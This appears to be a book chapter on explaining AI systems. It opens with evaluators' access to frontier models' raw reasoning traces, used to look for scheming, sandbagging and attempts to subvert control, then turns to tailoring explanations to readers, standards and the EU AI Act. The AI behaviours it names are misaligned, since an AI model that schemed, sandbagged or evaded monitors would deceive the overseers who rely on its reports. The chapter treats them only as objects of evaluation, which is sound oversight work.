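Several outside organisations could also read GPT-5's raw traces, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This let them look for scheming and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI acknowledged that some cases might be visible only in the trace, so a customer who reads only summaries could miss them.

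In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw trace. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

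Anthropic went further in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their conclusions instead.

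On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each of the four organisations. Only Transluce's own announcement explicitly mentions raw traces, but the other assignments give some indication:

| Evaluator and company | Access or task | Does it include raw traces? |
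|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly the same systems as the company's risk team | Very likely, as METR had them earlier in the year |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and many past transcripts | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of the model's attempts in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and of what the monitors flagged | Very likely, as such records normally contain the reasoning |
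| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Probably, as the second question is hard to answer without them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the models' internal workings | Uncertain, as this kind of analysis doesn't depend on them |

Transluce describes the limits of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything beyond what it has agreed to. Transluce states that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. NPR likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

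Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain publicly the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether safeguards would detect a model acting against its users.

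Evaluators who can read the traces can't necessarily show them to anyone else. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, though Transluce can disclose if this affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public won't be able to inspect the evidence and will have to rely on Transluce's account of it.

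## How can a system choose the right view for each reader?

A company that lets everyone read every trace must still decide what to show each person first. The program can infer what readers need from what they ask or seem to know. Readers can choose a view, for example by setting the level of detail. Or the designer can prepare a view for each role, such as a summary for lawyers. Designs often combine these methods.

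### Rating the reader and the steps

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a prototype from the early 1980s that grew out of the work on MYCIN. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The person who builds the knowledge base rates each concept's complexity and importance separately, because a complicated detail may matter for one disease but not another.

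The user's expertise, E, is the lower limit on complexity, since the program assumes that simpler concepts are obvious to this person. The upper limit, D, starts at E + 2, and a request for more detail raises it by another 2. The program mentions a concept c if at least one of these conditions holds:

- E ≤ complexity(c) ≤ D
- importance(c) ≥ E + 2
- c is the first or last concept in the chain

If it skips a concept, it joins the neighbours directly, so "A causes B" and "B causes C" become "A causes C".

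The chapter's main example is how an overactive parathyroid gland (hyperparathyroidism) leads to kidney stones. The gland's hormone stimulates osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. This releases calcium into the blood (hypercalcaemia), and some of it ends up in the urine and forms stones. The full chain has seven links. This is what the rule selects for two users:

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | User at level 3 | User at level 6 |
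|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | | |
| More osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Shown |
| Hypercalcaemia | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | Shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown |

The user at level 3 reads that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcaemia, which causes kidney stones. If this user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises from 5 to 7, which adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The user at level 6 gets five links straight away. Hypercalcaemia is too simple for this user, but it stays because its importance is exactly 2 points above the user's level.

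The chapter gives only a few sample runs. Applying the rule at every level, with the default amount of detail, produces a less orderly pattern:

| Expertise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links shown | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A complete beginner gets as many links as a user at level 6. At level 1, an importance of 3 is enough for a concept to be shown, so bone breakdown appears even though its complexity is 6. At level 7, hypercalcaemia disappears, although no concept in the chain has a higher importance. At level 10, the only link left is that hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. That might be enough to remind a specialist of the connection, but not to answer a specialist who asks how the program reached its conclusion, as the professionals in Mao's experiment did.

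The rules that link concepts have complexity ratings too. Sometimes two concepts suit the user but the rule linking them is too difficult, usually because it condenses a mechanism that nobody entered step by step. The program then adds a short text about the mechanism to justify the rule.

In one example, the program infers from bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The stored text explains how bilirubin gets from the fetus's blood into the fluid. Because this inference runs from effect to cause, the program also lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. The reader therefore learns that the conclusion isn't certain.

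Always showing both ends of the chain would help with Tony's outdated menu. If the chain runs from crab dish to seafood dish to seafood course to white wine, readers at every level would see the crab dish. They still wouldn't see that the dish came from an old file, because the method selects concepts, not sources.

### Changing the kind of description

Paris argues in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988) that readers with different knowledge need different kinds of information, and that Wallis and Shortliffe had mainly varied the amount. Paris bases this argument on comparing encyclopedias for adults with those for children, and car manuals for mechanics with those for novices.

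Texts for knowledgeable readers mostly described an object's parts and their properties, while texts for beginners mostly followed the process that makes the object work. For example, an adult encyclopedia's entry on the telephone lists the handset's parts, a receiver and a transmitter, and describes each in turn. A children's encyclopedia follows the sound from the speaker's mouth to a vibrating disc, through grains of carbon that let more or less current pass, and along the line to the receiver.

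The children's version spells out causes and effects that the adult version leaves out, so it isn't a shortened adult version. Paris suggests that experts, unlike beginners, can work out how the object functions from a list of its parts.

Paris built this into a program called TAILOR. Its user model lists the objects a person knows and the basic concepts, such as electricity, that they understand, rather than rating their expertise on a scale. TAILOR describes an object by its parts if the user knows the object, the more general type it belongs to, or at least half of its functionally important parts. Otherwise, it describes how the object works. It then makes a similar choice for each part.

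Suppose a user knows about loudspeakers but not microphones, and asks about the telephone. The receiver is a type of loudspeaker, so the user knows one of the two main parts, and TAILOR starts by listing the parts. The transmitter is a type of microphone, which the user doesn't know about, so TAILOR switches to explaining the process: sound waves hit a diaphragm, which vibrates and varies the current. It then returns to describing parts. For a telephone with three important parts, TAILOR can produce eight such descriptions, which matches two choices for each part (2 × 2 × 2).

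TAILOR describes devices, but Paris thought the approach could also help to explain an expert system's behaviour. A newcomer to the wine adviser might need an explanation of how the program identifies the type of course and then looks up a wine for it. Someone who already knows how the adviser works could manage with just the menu entry and the rule about seafood.

### How does the program know what the reader knows?

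Neither program does the hardest part, which is working out what the reader already knows. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype gets the level of expertise from the user. TAILOR starts with a ready-made list of objects the user knows and adds the objects it has described.

Paris lists some clues to a user's expertise. Someone who asks whether a disk drive has three bearings probably knows more than someone who asks what a tape recorder is. Asking the same question twice suggests that the first answer required too much knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe add that a physician who knows the detailed biochemistry of one part of the hormone system probably knows it for the others. They also wanted the program to update its model of a user before answering if the user asks about something the model had marked as known. They put little emphasis on this in their experiments.

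Such corrections depend on the reader asking, which Gilbert found people seldom do with computers. This is a bigger problem for inferred views than for a full trace, which at least shows the step the reader needs.

If readers set the level of detail themselves, the system does not have to guess it, but they may not bother. MYCIN's users could add a number after WHY to combine several rules into one higher-level explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe found that they seldom did, and concluded that the program should ideally recognise when a summary was appropriate. Readers who do choose may pick the format they like over the one that helps them, as the popularity of plans in Lim and colleagues' study suggests.

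A single number is also a crude measure of a reader's knowledge, whether the program infers it or the reader enters it. A kidney specialist might rate a 9 for the last links of the kidney-stone chain and a 4 for the first. TAILOR's list handles this better because it records knowledge object by object. But somebody has to fill in the list, and a person who half understands microphones has to be recorded as knowing all about them or nothing.

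*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a design guideline from the business software company SAP, has designers prepare two linked explanations, so the system doesn't need to rate the reader. The simple explanation gives the main reasons ("Why?"), and the detailed one covers the supporting data and the system's performance ("How?"). SAP intends the detailed explanation for advanced users and for high-risk situations, which is sensible because a beginner with a lot to lose may need more detail than an expert making a routine decision.

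### One view for each role

If designers know who will read an explanation, they can prepare views in advance. The Tabulator data browser had such views for a program that checked whether people had used data in line with a policy.

In a scenario from MIT CSAIL, a student, Sam, gets an extension on a paper after saying she is ill in bed. The door-card log shows her entering the laboratory 45 minutes later. A teaching assistant notices this, and a professor files a complaint with a disciplinary committee, accusing Sam of lying. But the policy in the scenario allows card data to count against someone only in a criminal investigation. The program concludes that the accusation doesn't comply with the policy, without judging whether Sam lied.

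The installation guide from MIT CSAIL describes two panes for presenting such a result. In the explanation pane, the reader clicks "Why?" and sees a reason and its premises. Each click on "More Information" adds the next reason from the proof and replaces the premises, until the proof ends. The "Lawyer's View" instead summarizes what the policy's rule is meant to do, which intermediate rules the program applied, and the final rule.

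Both panes draw on the same proof, and anyone can open either by clicking an icon, so Sam could read the lawyer's summary and her lawyer could go through the proof. The summary's quality depends on whoever wrote the policy, because its explanation of the rule's purpose comes from a comment in the policy file. If there is no comment, the summary only refers the lawyer to the policy.

Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, propose a more systematic way to derive views for different recipients. They start from a timed automaton, a formal model of a system as a set of states with rules and clocks that govern the moves between them. Their example controls a self-driving car at a junction. Each car has a priority that rises while it waits, and only the car with the highest priority may go. The process has five stages:

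1. Connect every action in the model with its possible reasons.
2. Hide actions that are irrelevant to what needs explaining, such as updates to the counters for started and aborted manoeuvres.
3. Hide what this type of reader doesn't need. A passenger's version keeps only starting and aborting a turn, while an engineer's could keep the internal variables.
4. Add information that the model lacks, such as traffic rules, and put technical conditions into words.
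5. Adjust the result to the individual while the system is in use.

The last stage brings back the other two methods. Passengers can ask the system to add detail or hide an explanation, and the system can notice that someone has become familiar with a situation. Schwammberger and Klös present this as a plan that they had not implemented.

### Starting from the question

The same person can ask for quite different things within a minute. *Explanation Ontology* therefore sorts explanations by the question they answer. It is a formal vocabulary for system designers, and it covers 15 types of explanation, each with sample questions and the conditions a system has to meet. Here are five of them, applied to the wine adviser:

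| Question | Type of explanation | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| What steps led to this wine? | Trace-based | A record of the steps |
| Why white rather than red? | Contrastive | The facts behind white, and those that would have led to red |
| What if the dish were beef? | Counterfactual | A different input and the resulting recommendation |
| Have you recommended this for similar meals? | Case-based | At least one similar earlier case |
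| Whom can I ask to review this? | Responsibility | The people responsible for the system |

The conditions are also written in logic, so a reasoning program can classify an explanation automatically. For example, if a recipe program recommends spiced cauliflower soup because of the season, the reasoning program labels the explanation "contextual". The labels also help designers plan what a system must store. To answer "Why not red?", for instance, it must store facts about the rejected option too.

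Knowing the right type doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and one type may not be enough. The ontology's creators consulted clinicians, who preferred a combination of types, tied to broader medical knowledge.

### What do standards and the law require?

*IEEE 7001*, a standard for autonomous systems, grades transparency on a separate scale for each group of people. *IEEE P7001*, which describes the draft standard, lists five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A delivery robot that records everything it does might rate well for investigators and badly for the pedestrians it passes. The scales grade the system, so a high level doesn't prove that anyone understood the system.

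The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between recipients. These are its main provisions on explanation for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness:

| Recipient | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Organisation that uses the system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output (Article 13) |
| Person who oversees it | The means to interpret the output and to disregard it (Article 14) |
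| Person affected by a decision | Notice that the system is involved (Article 26) and, for some decisions, an explanation of its role and of the decision's main elements (Article 86) |
| Authorities | Documentation and logs on request (Article 21) |

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the law, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so these dates alone don't determine when people can rely on it.

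The Act doesn't give the person affected a right to the full trace, and the trace might not contain what they want. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation of how a decision came about from reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person it affects. They call these reasons "justifications", using the word more broadly than for the domain reason behind a rule. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that such reasons also help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision. A trace can show a rejected applicant the bank's debt limit, but it will include why that limit is fair only if somebody has recorded the argument.

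### Can separate views leave people with conflicting accounts?

*Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) presents one loan decision using several types of explanation. Alex earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it towards debts, which is 40 per cent. The program rejects anyone at 35 per cent or above. Charlie, who has the same income but pays $1,000 towards debts, gets the loan.

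| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Trace-based | Alex's debts and income, the calculation of 40 per cent, and the rule with its limit |
| Simple | Alex isn't eligible because Alex is a person and has a ratio of 0.4 |
| Contrastive | Alex and Charlie have the same income but different debts, ratios and credit scores (680 and 700) |

All three versions are true, but they could lead to different actions. The simple one omits the limit, so Alex can't tell how far to reduce the debts. The contrastive one could prompt Alex to improve a credit score that played no part in the rejection. Only the trace shows that the payments would have to fall below $1,750 a month to get under the limit.

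The self-driving car's explanations could contradict each other more plainly. Just before turning, the car aborts if another car's priority exceeds its own by a set amount. The passenger's explanation adds the traffic rule that emergency vehicles have right of way. But priority also rises with waiting time, so an ordinary car that had waited long enough could presumably trigger the same condition. The passenger would then be told about an emergency vehicle that an engineer couldn't find in the data.

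The usual reply to this objection is that every view should link back to one stored trace, as Shi and DiFranzo recommend for agents. Each sentence could list the numbers of the steps it relies on. If Alex clicked on the credit score, the system would find no step in the rejection that used it. The passenger's sentence would link to a priority value, not to an ambulance. Readers could still see different views, but they could use the trace to settle disagreements.

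This works only if nobody has edited the stored trace to suit one of the views. Jacobi's *AIR* describes the policy language behind Tabulator's explanations. The reasoner records which premises each conclusion depends on, but a policy's author can hide rules or replace the recorded premises with others, to shorten explanations and avoid revealing too much of the policy. Replacing premises is more worrying because the resulting account may look complete. An auditor would need a copy of the record from before such changes.

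Links also help less with a language model, whose trace may be unfaithful or hidden from customers.

### Does adapting the explanation help?

The papers behind these methods give more evidence that the methods are feasible than that they help readers. Wallis and Shortliffe give sample runs but report no test with users. Paris shows that writers describe things differently for different audiences, but acknowledges that finding exactly when to switch between the two kinds of description would take a thorough psychological study. The evaluation in *Explanation Ontology* checks whether the vocabulary can answer designers' questions and how many kinds of explanation it covers, not whether readers make better decisions.

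An adapted explanation might outperform a standard one simply because it is better written. To test whether matching the text to the reader helps, researchers could also give the text for level 3 to readers at level 6, and the reverse. If matching helps, each group should do better with the text for its own level.

The test should also include errors. If the knowledge base contained a false claim about osteoclasts, users at level 6 might notice it, but users at level 3 would see only that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcaemia and might rate their short explanation as perfectly clear.
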